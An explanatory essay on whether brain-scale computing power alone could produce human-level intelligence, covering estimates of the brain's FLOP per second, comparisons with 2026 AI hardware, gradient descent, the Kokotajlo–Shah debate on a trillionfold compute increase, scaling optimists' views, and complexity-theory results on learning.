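# Could brain-scale computing power alone produce human-level intelligence?

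## What brain-scale computing power means

A machine has brain-scale computing power if it can carry out about as many useful operations per second as a human brain. The idea has a long history in artificial intelligence (AI), because for decades the brain was the only working example of human-level intelligence that anyone could measure. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil used it in well-known forecasts. They estimated the brain's processing power and extended the trend in computer hardware to find the year in which computers would match it.

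Some people hold that once computers reach brain-scale computing power, human-level intelligence will follow with little further insight. Others answer that a brain-sized network does nothing useful until its connections are right, and that finding the right connections is most of the work of producing intelligence. The two sides often argue about different claims, partly because "brain-scale" is a loose quantity and "computing power alone" can mean several things.

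### Networks, wiring and weights

A neural network is a set of simple units that pass numbers to one another. Its wiring, or connectivity, is which units feed which. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly the sending unit affects the receiving one. To run the network, a computer multiplies each unit's value by the weight on each of its outgoing connections, adds up the products that arrive at each receiving unit, and applies a fixed rule to the sum, such as passing it on if it is positive and passing on zero otherwise. The results feed the next units, and so on to the output. The large language models behind today's chatbots are networks of this general kind.

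A brain cell, or neuron, sends brief electrical pulses called spikes down a long, branching fibre that meets other neurons at junctions called synapses. When a spike reaches a synapse, it releases chemicals that push the receiving neuron's voltage up or down. If the voltage crosses a threshold, that neuron sends a spike of its own. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) explains that neuroscientists often summarise the expected size of the push as a synaptic weight. Experience changes these weights and also adds and removes synapses.

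Running a network is a separate task from finding its weights. A network with weights that let it translate French needs the same number of operations per run as a network with the same wiring and random weights. A machine's speed in operations per second therefore determines how large a network it can run, but not how well that network performs.

### From neurons to operations per second

Computation is usually measured in FLOP, and hardware speed in FLOP per second. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on real-valued numbers. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy on how many FLOP per second would be enough to do any cognitive task a human brain can do. His result relies most on a method that multiplies quantities together.

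An estimate of the brain's computing power starts with the number of neurons, which textbooks put at 86 billion. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Goriely (2024) traced that number to four male brains and calculated that they show only that the average lies between 73 and 99 billion. Five female brains in another study gave 61 to 73 billion. Roberto Lent, whose group did the second study, nonetheless defended the usual figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025). The dispute hardly matters here, because the other inputs to the estimate are uncertain by factors of ten.

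One of those is the number of synapses, which most estimates put between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵. Another is how often a neuron fires. Some neurons can exceed 100 spikes per second, and many older estimates of brain power assumed an average of that order. Carlsmith thinks it far too high, chiefly because spikes cost energy: on one calculation, an average of 1.8 spikes per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. With an average of 0.1 to 1 per second instead,

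10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes through synapses per second.

In the simplest model, imitating each of those events takes one FLOP, because a spike just adds the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP in case real synapses are more complicated, which raises the top of the range to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Determining whether each neuron fires takes additional computation. Carlsmith's shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), estimates this at 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP per second per neuron, which for 10¹¹ neurons is again 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

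The estimate must also cover learning, since synapses change while the brain works. Carlsmith guesses that learning takes no more computation than signalling, but counts this among the largest uncertainties in the estimate. The brain's other signals, such as slow-spreading chemicals and the activity of non-neuronal cells, probably add little because most are slower, rarer or less precisely aimed than spikes, though this is a reasonable assumption that has not been established.

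A cross-check starts from what machines can already do. A network called EfficientNet-B2 sorts photographs into a thousand categories using about 10⁹ FLOP per image. People recognise roughly ten images a second, so matching that speed takes 10¹⁰ FLOP per second. Suppose that this task occupies 1% of the visual cortex, that the visual cortex holds 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons, and that human-level recognition would need 100 times as much computation as the network uses. The estimate for the whole brain is then 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. Carlsmith calls these inputs "very made-up", so the agreement with the first method is weak evidence, but it does count a little against the first method being wrong by a factor of a million.

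Physics sets a rough upper limit on the brain's computing power. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, so an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform at most about 7 × 10²¹ ordinary FLOP per second. The limit is not strict, because the brain need not work by operations that resemble FLOP.

Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough, that anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ is plausible, and that there is less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10²¹. These estimates all assume "the right software, which may be very hard to create".

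### Why brain operations do not convert cleanly

The brain has no instruction counter, so any estimate of its computing power depends on what one counts. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers mentally takes a good deal of time and an enormous number of spikes, while a computer does it in one operation. By that measure, the brain performs far less than one operation per spike. But a single synapse contains thousands of interacting molecules, and a simulation that followed them all would need vastly more than one FLOP per spike. The estimate also depends on whether one counts spikes or time steps. A simulation that updates every synapse a thousand times a second, whether or not a spike has arrived, performs 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates per second. The number of FLOPs would then depend on how many each update takes.

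Published estimates vary widely, accordingly. A survey by the research group AI Impacts, *Brain performance in FLOPS* (2015), found estimates from 10¹² to 10²⁸ FLOPS. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶ as a convention, within a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷, and states that the question "has no canonical answer". *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives a higher range of 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.72 × 10¹⁸. It multiplies 1,000 to 10,000 FLOP per neuron by the fastest rate at which a neuron could fire, 1,000 to 2,000 times a second. No brain could supply enough energy for all its neurons to fire that fast, so the result is better read as a theoretical peak than as a measure of what brains do.

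The widest ranges are for a different goal, copying a particular brain in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) says the hardware needs for this are still "radically uncertain" and cites a range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰. Matching a brain's abilities may take much less computing power than copying how it works.

Carlsmith compares estimating the brain's computing power to counting the bricks in a bridge. Someone who wants to build a brick bridge, and knows of only one existing bridge, can count its bricks and learn that that many is enough. The count doesn't show how few would do. If the existing bridge is made of steel, they can't work out how many bricks it is "equivalent" to without specifying what the new bridge is for. The figure of 10¹⁵ is likewise an estimate of how much computing power would be sufficient for a given set of tasks.

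### One chip and one data centre in 2026

NVIDIA's Rubin, an AI chip that went into full production in 2026, performs 1.75 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second with 8-bit numbers, according to the specifications in NVIDIA's *Vera Rubin NVL72*. The more prominent figure of 5 × 10¹⁶ applies to less precise 4-bit numbers and to networks in which the chip can skip many of the multiplications. The 8-bit figure is a fair comparison because Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit precision would be adequate for synapses. One chip has more than 17 times the central estimate for a brain, and a rack of 72 has about 12 times the top of the plausible range.

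At one byte per synapse, storing the weights for 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses would take 100 to 1,000 terabytes of memory. The chip has 0.288 terabytes, and the rack's 72 chips have 20.7 in total, so the weights would fill about 5 to 50 racks. Carlsmith's estimates assume that memory and the speed of moving data are not the bottleneck, but they would be for a single chip running a network with as many weights as a brain has synapses.

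The largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, removes that objection. The research group Epoch AI estimates its capacity at 1,475,000 times that of an H100, an older NVIDIA chip used as a standard for comparison. Epoch AI's *Methodology* rates one H100 at 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at 8 bits, which gives the site a theoretical peak of about 2.9 × 10²¹. That is nearly three million times the central estimate for a brain, 10¹⁵, and almost three times the 10²¹ that Carlsmith thought unlikely to be necessary. Epoch AI works largely from satellite photographs, permits and company statements, and its figures for a site's power are usually right to within a factor of 1.4. An error of that size would not change the comparison with the brain estimate, but a somewhat larger one could put the site below 10²¹.

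On the central estimate the threshold is not even recent. In 2020 the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku already performed 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

### How gradient descent finds weights

The standard way to set a network's weights is gradient descent. A network with two weights is enough to show it.

Suppose a network's inputs are the number of apples and the number of pears in a bag, and its output is a guess at the bag's price. The two weights are the guessed prices of an apple and a pear, and both start at 1. A bag with one apple and two pears costs 5, but the network's output is 1 + 2 = 3. Squaring the difference gives an error of 4.

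Next, we calculate how a small change in each weight would alter the error. Raising the apple weight by 0.01 moves the output to 3.01 and cuts the error by about 0.04. Raising the pear weight by 0.01 moves the output to 3.02, because there are two pears, and cuts the error by about 0.08. So we raise both weights, the pear weight by twice as much, to 1.2 and 1.4. The output becomes 1.2 + 2.8 = 4, and the error falls to 1. The slope is now half as steep, so the next step is half as long. It brings the weights to 1.3 and 1.6, the output to 4.5 and the error to 0.25.

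Repeated steps bring the weights towards 1.4 and 1.8, which fit this bag perfectly. They may still be wrong, since an apple at 3 and a pear at 1 would fit it just as well. Only more bags, with different mixtures, can show which weights are right, so training needs plenty of data as well as plenty of arithmetic.

Large networks use gradient descent in the same way, with billions of weights or more. A computer can work out which way to change every weight to reduce the error, with only a few times the computation needed to run the network once. Someone who tried changes blindly would have to run the network again after each one. But gradient descent needs an error that responds smoothly to small changes, and it works within the wiring the engineers have chosen.

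Training a network also takes far more computation than running it. According to figures Carlsmith cites, the image-recognition network ResNet-152 takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one picture and took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, played about five million games against itself in training. A machine just fast enough to run a brain-sized network in real time could therefore be much too slow to train one. The total computation needed for training has to be estimated separately, and candidates range from the amount in one human childhood to the amount in all of animal evolution.

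### Three readings of "compute alone"

The claim that brain-scale compute is enough by itself can mean any of the following:

- (a) Brain-scale hardware running an untuned network, with its weights still at their random starting values, is enough.
- (b) Brain-scale hardware is enough together with a simple learning rule that researchers already have, such as gradient descent, and plentiful data.
- (c) Brain-scale hardware makes the remaining research easy. People will still need better methods, but will find them quickly once they have the machines to try them on.

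Reading (a) is the literal one, and it is hard to find anyone who defends it. Moravec and Kurzweil both accepted that software was a further problem, and Kurzweil gave it a chapter. Reading (a) still matters because people sometimes treat an objection to it, that an untuned network does nothing useful, as if it also refuted the other two readings.

Whether (b) is true depends largely on what counts as "simple". Gradient descent takes a few lines to state, but somebody must also choose the wiring, the measure of error and the data, and a critic can argue that the insight lies in those choices. Carlsmith distinguishes the processing power that would suffice to run a capable system from the processing power at which some realistic training process could find one, and estimates only the first. So one can accept 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for the brain and reject (b) without contradiction.

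Reading (c) is closest to Moravec's position that "computer power is the pacing factor for AI". It concerns how fast researchers make discoveries, so a mathematical result about networks cannot refute it on its own. It can also be true when (b) is false, for example, if several new ideas are missing and each needs large experiments to show that it works. The history of the field is the natural test, but the result depends on where one puts the threshold. If the threshold is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the easy period should have begun before 2020. If it is 10²¹, the period could not have begun before the middle of 2025, when Epoch AI still put the largest data centre at 300,000 H100s, or about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second.

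## The argument that wiring and weights must be searched for

The main objection to relying on hardware concerns the settings of a brain-sized network, meaning its wiring and its weights together. Someone has to find settings that work. As a chain of premises, the argument goes like this:

1. A brain-sized network has an astronomical number of possible settings.
2. Almost all of them do nothing useful.
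3. Evolution found settings that work through trial and error, over a vast number of animals and generations.
4. We cannot afford a search of that size.
5. So brain-scale hardware will not produce human-level intelligence without a shortcut, meaning some way to reach good settings with far less search.

The first premise is simple arithmetic. If a network has 10¹⁴ connections and each weight can take 256 values, the number of possible settings for a single choice of wiring is a 1 followed by about 240 trillion zeros. The second is hard to doubt, since a network with random weights gives more or less random output. The third is broadly true, though estimates of how much computation evolution involved differ by many orders of magnitude. The weak step is the inference from these premises to the claim that the search must take more computation than is feasible.

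### Why the size of the search space settles little

A lock with 100 dials, each with ten digits, has 10¹⁰⁰ combinations, so a thief who tries them blindly will never open it. But if each dial clicks at its correct digit, the thief can set the dials one by one and needs at most 1,000 tries. The number of combinations is the same in both cases, so the difference in difficulty comes from whether the searcher can tell when an answer is partly correct.

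How long the search takes also depends on how common good settings are. If one in a million works, finding one takes about a million random tries on average, however many settings there are in total.

The same point holds for a real network, GPT-3, which the pseudonymous writer Gwern discussed in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). This OpenAI language model has 175 billion weights. Even if each weight could take only two values, the number of possible settings would have more than 50 billion digits. Training took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Running the network on a single word takes roughly 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP, one multiplication and one addition per weight. A blind search with the training budget could therefore have tried fewer than a trillion settings, on one word each. Gradient descent used that budget to find weights that let GPT-3 translate, unscramble anagrams and do some arithmetic. Training succeeded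 even though the premises about the size of the space and the rarity of good settings were both true of GPT-3.

Evolution's search was enough to produce human intelligence, but that doesn't show that a search of that size is necessary. The conditions were often bad for producing intelligence, since natural selection favours survival and reproduction and only sometimes favours intelligence.

The argument therefore depends on the unstated premise that no practical method can find good settings with much less computation than evolution used. Given this premise, the conclusion follows almost regardless of how many settings there are, and without it, even an astronomical number of settings does not establish the conclusion. Proofs that some learning problems are intractable in the worst case are relevant to this premise, but the problems that brains solve may not resemble those worst cases.

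One reason to believe something close to this is the machine-learning researcher Awni Hannun's argument, in *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* (2021), that most of the computation behind human intelligence took place during evolution. A child becomes remarkably capable in a few years, but only because of a genome that took nearly four billion years to evolve, about 10⁹ times as long. That factor compares lengths of time, not numbers of operations. Hannun also concedes that learning within a lifetime may be "smart" and evolution "dumb", so an hour of learning may achieve more than an hour of evolution.

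Hannun's more useful point is that designers face a trade-off. The more they build in, the less is left to search for, but the more likely it is that a wrong assumption rules out the solution. If they build in almost nothing, most of the computation goes to uninteresting behaviour, and it can be hard even to recognise that an evolutionary process has begun. Hannun suggests starting from a digital counterpart of the first large multicellular organisms, because they are simple enough to specify and starting there skips a stage that took natural evolution a very long time. The suggestion relies on a single case, life on Earth, and on a curve of biological complexity that Hannun drew by personal judgement. Hannun concludes that researchers should use more computing power to search for designs, so the argument gives little reason to discount computing power.

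The argument's conclusion is also weaker than it may sound. It refutes reading (a), the untuned network. But someone who holds reading (b), hardware plus a simple learning rule, can accept both its premises and its conclusion, because gradient descent is itself a shortcut. The remaining dispute is about how much searching is still needed when existing shortcuts are used.

### What a trillion times more computing power could find

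Daniel Kokotajlo, a philosopher who forecasts AI progress, turned that dispute into a thought experiment. *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (Kokotajlo 2021) supposes that in 2016 computers suddenly became a trillion times faster, with memory and bandwidth to match. ("OOMs" are orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.) A project like GPT-3 would then have had about 10³⁵ FLOP for training instead of about 10²³. Kokotajlo asks how likely it is that researchers would have built transformative AI by the end of 2020. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, which is not quite the same as human-level intelligence.

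Kokotajlo thinks nobody should doubt the power of unlimited computation, because a large enough network can represent any function and one can always search over designs. The real question is whether a "large but not too large" amount will be enough, and he put the probability at 90%. He read an influential forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra as implying only about 50%.

He supported the answer with five imaginary projects. One would train a brain-sized version of AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, on 30,000 different games and the text of the internet. Another would build a language model with 10¹⁷ weights, whose copies would split up tasks among themselves. A third would run an evolutionary search over engineering designs in detailed simulations. The other two would search for minds more directly.

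One of those, "Crystal Nights", would replay evolution in a virtual world. On Cotra's estimate this would take about 10⁴¹ FLOP, a million times more than the budget. Kokotajlo listed ways to do better than nature:

- start with large-brained land animals;
- make big brains cheap to maintain;
- let parents pass on some of what their brains have learned;
- raise the mutation rate, and step in when a species gets stuck;
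- fill the world with puzzles that dispense food when a creature solves them.

He pointed out that breeders turned wolves into dogs much faster than natural selection would have, so breeding for intelligence should be faster too. He guessed that the first item would save a factor of ten or a hundred but gave no figures for the rest, so most of the missing factor of a million is conjecture.

The "Neuromorph" project drew the most argument. Researchers would scan a human brain as well as they could and build a simulation to match, filling in whatever the scan missed with random but biologically plausible details. Kokotajlo used a detailed neuron model that needs 1.2 million FLOP per second, which gives about 10¹⁷ FLOP per second for the whole brain and at most 10²⁵ FLOP for a simulated year. He thought the first attempt would probably produce "gibberish". But the available compute would be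 enough for 10¹⁰ such years, or 100,000 generations of 100,000 brains. The search would adjust the neurons' parameters, the rules by which they change and their starting conditions in each generation, in the hope of eventually finding something intelligent.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that nobody had managed this even for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Simulating 100 generations of 100 worms, with each worm simulated for a day, would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which Shah estimated would cost about $3. He asked why the method had not already produced a convincing worm if it worked for humans.

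Kokotajlo gave two answers. First, Neuromorph only had to produce something competent, not reproduce a particular brain, whereas worm researchers were probably trying to reproduce the worm accurately. Second, a worm might be harder to simulate per neuron than a person. Every worm has the same 302 neurons in the same places, so its genes may give each neuron individual instructions, which human genes could not do for 100 billion neurons. Shah was largely unpersuaded, because even if worms were 100 times harder, the cost would be $300, and researchers had already tried a genetic algorithm, a form of simulated evolution, on the worm.

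Kokotajlo then asked what Shah expected to happen if someone ran the project. Shah replied that a great deal was underspecified:

- **Wiring.** Would a random network with the right average number of connections do, or does it need something more precise?
- **Inputs.** Which neurons receive signals from outside, how many of them are there, and how do they connect to the rest?
- **Body.** Which hormones matter, and would the simulation need a whole body to produce them? A whole body would cost far more.
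- **Development.** Should the simulation grow each new brain from DNA, and should the result resemble a baby's brain or an adult's?

Shah expected the researchers to get gibberish forever if they simply picked answers. If they searched over all the possibilities, "you run out of your compute budget very quickly". Shah thought that some details always turn out to be very difficult, and that people discover which ones only by trying. Shah therefore did not claim that any particular item on the list would cause the failure, and good answers to all four questions would not have changed Shah's mind.

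Kokotajlo replied that he had heard neural networks "want to work". He thought the search was more likely to produce a system about as good as an ordinary artificial network of the same size than to produce gibberish forever. Ordinary architectures are simple, so the search would surely try something like them. With further selection, it might rediscover many of evolution's tricks and bypass others. He still gave Neuromorph a better than even chance, though he called it the least promising of the five projects and said Shah's objections had lowered his estimate.

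He also asked for a reason to think that the missing details were too many for a trillionfold increase to make up for. Shah, pointing to Cotra's report, argued that engineers don't usually design things much better than evolution does, that evolution's product took a lot of resources to create, and that reproducing it with current technology might well take more than the extra twelve orders of magnitude. The discussion ended after they agreed that neither had studied the worm literature closely.

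Shah has the better of the argument about Neuromorph, I think it is fair to say on the merits of one step in particular.

Networks tend to work when engineers train them by gradient descent on a suitable error. A simulation of biologically detailed neurons lacks this advantage until someone supplies a learning rule that works in it. If the search succeeded only by using ordinary architectures, the success would be due to gradient descent, and the brain scan would have added little. The worm is weaker evidence because few people had wanted a simulated worm that merely worked.

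The exchange is less informative about the other projects. A later reviewer complained that Kokotajlo's examples describe the inputs but leave readers to imagine the results. Fifty thousand rounds of selection sounds like a lot, the reviewer argued, but nobody knows what it would achieve. Kokotajlo later lowered his estimate from 90% to 80%. He wrote that performance might stop improving steadily with size, or that the most important tasks might need training on very long episodes, which would take much more computing power.

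### What the scaling optimists assumed

Scaling optimists expect more computing power, used with simple general methods, to supply most of what human-level intelligence needs. None of their best-known texts defends reading (a). Each relies on some method of finding good settings, though the methods differ.

*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) comes closest to treating hardware as the whole problem. Moravec started from the retina, which detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions per detection, so matching a retina takes 10⁹ instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes 10¹⁴. He predicted that home computers would reach that speed before 2030.

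As evidence that hardware sets the pace, he cited a long stall. Between 1960 and 1990 computers became 100,000 times more powerful, but AI researchers had less and less money to spend on each machine, and their programs stayed at around a million instructions per second. After 1990 the power available to them doubled every year, and programs began to read print, transcribe speech and steer cars. This fits reading (c), but it cannot show that hardware alone caused the progress, because the methods changed over the same years.

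Moravec described how programs for reading printed text came to rely on learning as computers got faster. At 10 million instructions per second, they used hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Past 100 million, they began to learn unusual typefaces from examples, and the newest programs learned everything that way. He expected large computers at the factory, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one in a robot, to do the training and then copy the results into each machine. So Moravec assumed a learning method, and far more computing power for training a robot than for running it.

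Kurzweil put more weight on copying. Replying to critics in Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he named the human brain as the source of the missing software. He described the brain as hundreds of regions with different types of neurons and patterns of connection, rather than one big neural net, and expected detailed models of all of them within thirty years. His example was Lloyd Watts's software model of more than a dozen brain regions involved in hearing, which helped a speech recogniser pick out one speaker against background noise.

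Kurzweil's argument is weakest on timing. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* notes that in his 2005 book he argued that knowledge of the brain was growing exponentially, but never measured that growth in years or compared it with hardware growth. Even if neuroscience advances quickly, the software may not be ready when the hardware is.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) lists four requirements for a machine that learns as a child does: hardware performing 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, suitable learning rules, an adequate initial architecture and a rich stream of sensory input. Cameras and microphones could already supply the input. Bostrom thought the brain probably used only a few learning rules and that neuroscience was close to knowing them. He was more worried about the architecture, because the project would become unexpectedly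 hard if the brain relied on "a colossal amount of genetic hardwiring", with a separate and hopelessly complicated inborn design for each mental function.

That is the biological version of the search argument's unstated premise, and Bostrom thought it was probably false. Among other evidence, he cited an experiment in which researchers rerouted visual signals to the hearing area of newborn ferrets' brains, and the area came to respond to visual features. He guessed that neuroscientists might know enough by 2012, though in 2008 he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%.

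Bostrom was wrong about which method would scale. He wrote in 1998 that backpropagation, the procedure that calculates the slopes for gradient descent, worked only for networks of up to a few thousand neurons, and that training time rose dramatically beyond that. OpenAI used it to train GPT-3 in 2020. A sceptic in 1998 could reasonably have said that no known method would find the weights of a very large network, and Bostrom, though an optimist, would have partly agreed.

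In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019) argues that methods that make use of growing computing power have beaten methods built on human knowledge in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He names search and learning as two kinds of method that seem to scale without limit. In his account, more computing power helps only when one of these methods uses it.

Like the people who stress how hard the search is, Sutton considers the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex." He concludes that engineers should stop trying to build them in by hand and instead build methods that let machines find that complexity. His own examples still leave some room for design, since modern vision networks have convolution built in, an arrangement that applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image.

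Gwern makes the boldest claim of the group, but it depends on researchers first finding an architecture that scales. According to the "strong scaling hypothesis", they can then simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge as the easiest way to do well on all the data. Gwern doubted this in 2004, when no general algorithms existed "that you could just throw compute at".

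The essay also explains that the search might be feasible because a model learning to predict text gets credit for every partial success. Random guessing gives an error of 8 bits per character. Learning which letters are common lowers it to about 5, learning to spell to 3 or 4, and learning which words go together to below 3. People reach about 0.7. The gains become smaller as the model improves. A model that always matched "he" and "she" to the right names would beat one that guessed by less than 0.02 bits per character, and mistakes in reasoning affect the error even less.

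Gwern suggests that a large network contains many smaller models, some of which memorise sums while others do arithmetic. The ones that memorise do well early in training, but the internet contains too many sums to store, so eventually a model that does arithmetic predicts better for its size. This was a conjecture in 2020, and Gwern noted that the whole approach could fail if it needed more text than exists or if the architecture could not represent abstract ideas.

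Gwern contrasts this with a "weak scaling hypothesis" and attributes the weaker view to the laboratory DeepMind. On that view, researchers must still invent the right algorithm for each part of a mammal's brain, and large computers mainly make it easier to search for those algorithms. This view is close to reading (c).

### The candidate shortcuts

The shortcuts in these texts save different kinds of search, as the table shows.

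| Shortcut | What it would save | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Testing each weight separately. For 10¹⁴ weights, that takes about 10¹⁴ runs per step; a gradient costs about as much as a few runs. | An error that responds smoothly, and wiring that can hold a solution |
| Designed architectures | Much of the search over wiring | Designers whose assumptions are right |
| Human-made data | Rediscovering what people have already worked out | Enough data, covering the skills wanted |
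| Copied brains | Most of the search over both wiring and weights | Detailed scans, and knowledge of how to turn them into a working model |
| Automated research | Much of the human work of finding better methods | AI that is already good at research, and computing power for its experiments |

GPT-3 combined three shortcuts: gradients, a designed architecture and human-made text. We therefore can't tell from its success how much each contributed. Human-made text is the one that evolution most clearly lacked. Gwern argues that people constantly produce text that depends on logic, causes and the behaviour of objects, and that a network can learn from this text without living through the events it describes.

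Automated research could in principle supply the other shortcuts, but Bostrom expected AI systems to speed up AI development once they had reached human level, which is too late to help them get there. Hannun proposed a version that could start earlier, in which evolutionary algorithms would design network architectures, much as learning had already replaced the hand design of feature detectors. Hannun acknowledged that in 2021 people still usually designed better architectures.

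## Mathematical results on how hard learning is

Several theorems in computer science seem to support the search argument's unstated premise that no practical shortcut beats evolution's search by much. The most ambitious, from 2024, concludes that no learning method can feasibly produce human-like AI from data. If that were right, reading (b), brain-scale hardware with a simple learning rule, would fail on any machine people could build.

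### What "intractable" means

A problem is intractable if the computation needed to solve it grows so fast with the size of the input that no realistic computer could solve large cases. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the input size n, such as n³. For n = 100, n³ is a million steps. A method that tries every on-off combination of 100 switches takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or about 10³⁰. A machine doing 10¹⁵ steps per second would need about 40 million years. Better hardware barely helps, since a machine a million times faster could handle only 20 more switches in the same time.

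Many problems have solutions that are easy to check but seem hard to find. For example, anyone can quickly check that a map uses only three colours and that no two neighbouring countries match, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method that finds such a colouring whenever one exists. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Three-colouring a map is NP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in NP. A polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem would yield one for every problem in NP. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, whether or not it is in NP itself.

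Most researchers believe that no such method exists, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP. *Respect the P v NP Problem*, a June 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity, still treats it as open.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so it rules out a method that is fast on every input but allows one that is fast on the inputs people have. For example, a map of countries in a single row is easy to colour with two colours. The same blog post argues that AI and other advances already bring most of the practical benefits people would expect if P equalled NP.

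### Training a network with three units

Stephen Judd proved in *Learning in Networks Is Hard* (1987) that finding a network's weights is NP-complete in the worst case. The problem is to decide, given a network with fixed wiring and a list of training examples, whether any choice of weights gives the right output on every example. It stays NP-complete even if the network has to get only two-thirds of the examples right.

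Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest showed in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network Is NP-Complete* (1988) that even very simple networks can be hard to train. Their network has n inputs but only three units. Two units each add up the weighted inputs and output "yes" if the sum reaches a threshold. In the basic version, the third outputs "yes" only if both of the others do.

Their proof turns a puzzle that is already known to be NP-complete into a training set. The puzzle is to divide some people into two teams so that no committee on a given list ends up entirely on one team. The network has one input per person, and the examples are as follows:

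- For each person, an example with only that person's input on. The right output is "no".
- For each committee, an example with all its members' inputs on. The right output is "yes".
- One example with every input off. The right output is "yes".

Suppose that some weights fit all the examples. Each person's example must get a "no" from at least one of the first two units, and we assign the person to that unit's team. The all-off example must get a "yes" from both units, so each threshold is zero or lower, and only a negative weight can produce a "no". If a whole committee were on one team, all its members would have negative weights at that unit. The sum of those weights would be lower than any one of them, so the unit would output "no" for the committee when it should output "yes". No committee is therefore entirely on one team, so the assignment solves the puzzle. Any solution to the puzzle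 also gives suitable weights, so a fast way to train this tiny network would also solve an NP-complete problem quickly.

Engineers nonetheless train networks with billions of weights, partly because ordinary training data does not encode a committee puzzle and partly because they can choose the network. Blum and Rivest described a case in which switching to a more powerful network made training easier. A small network may have only one way to fit its examples, and spare weights add many more.

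In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017), Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues assigned random labels to 50,000 small photographs, and gradient descent still found weights that fitted all of them. On new photographs the network did no better than chance, since the labels had no pattern to learn. Finding weights that also work on new cases is harder than fitting the training examples, and the theorems from the 1980s do not address that problem.

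### The Ingenia theorem

The 2024 theorem, from *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, is about new cases. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI from examples of human behaviour. They assume ideal conditions. The data contain no errors, the engineer may use any learning method, present or future, and a program that does the job exists. Every candidate program is also fast to run, so any difficulty must lie in finding the right one.

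They call the engineer's task AI-by-Learning. Situations and behaviours are strings of zeros and ones, and n is the length of a situation s. A distribution D determines how often each pair of situation and behaviour turns up. Out of the set B of all possible behaviours, a human in situation s might show any of those in a smaller set Bₛ. The engineer can draw samples from D and must find a program A, at most K bits long, for which

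Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

The left side is the probability that, in a random situation, the program does something a human might do. The fraction on the right is the score from random guessing. The last term, ε(n), is a small margin that may shrink as n grows, but no faster than one divided by some fixed power of n. The engineer may also fail most of the time, as long as the probability of success also shrinks no faster than that. If there are two possible behaviours and one is right, a program that scores 51% is good enough, even if the engineer finds such a program in only 1% of attempts.

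The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies samples of strings with yes-or-no labels and promises that either a fast program of at most k bits predicts every label, or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to find out which is true. Although the two cases are very different, Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that no polynomial-time method can reliably distinguish them, given standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP.

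Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a fast method for AI-by-Learning exists.
2. Give it the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, with the strings as situations, the labels as behaviours and K equal to k.
3. Run it many times, and test each program it produces on fresh samples.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer "perfect". Otherwise, answer "chance".

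If a perfect program exists, the method must sometimes find one that beats chance. Even if it succeeds in only 1% of runs, the probability that 1,000 runs all fail is about 0.00004. If no perfect program exists, no program of the permitted size beats chance noticeably, so the method cannot find one. A million fresh samples are enough to distinguish a score of 51% from 50%. The procedure would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Since that is impossible, no fast method for AI-by-Learning exists.

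Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that scaling up to situations of human complexity would take an astronomical amount of time and data, and that any system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which seems human only until someone tests it rigorously. They also argue that building one ability at a time would not help, because if engineers could quickly build the parts and put them together, they would have a fast method for building the whole, which the theorem rules out.

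### Human behaviour is not an arbitrary distribution

The problem is in step 2. D was introduced as the distribution of human behaviour, but its definition allows almost any distribution that a program could generate. This lets the proof give the learning method strings unrelated to human behaviour. A method that worked only on human behaviour might produce nonsense from those strings. It would then not help solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and there would be no contradiction.

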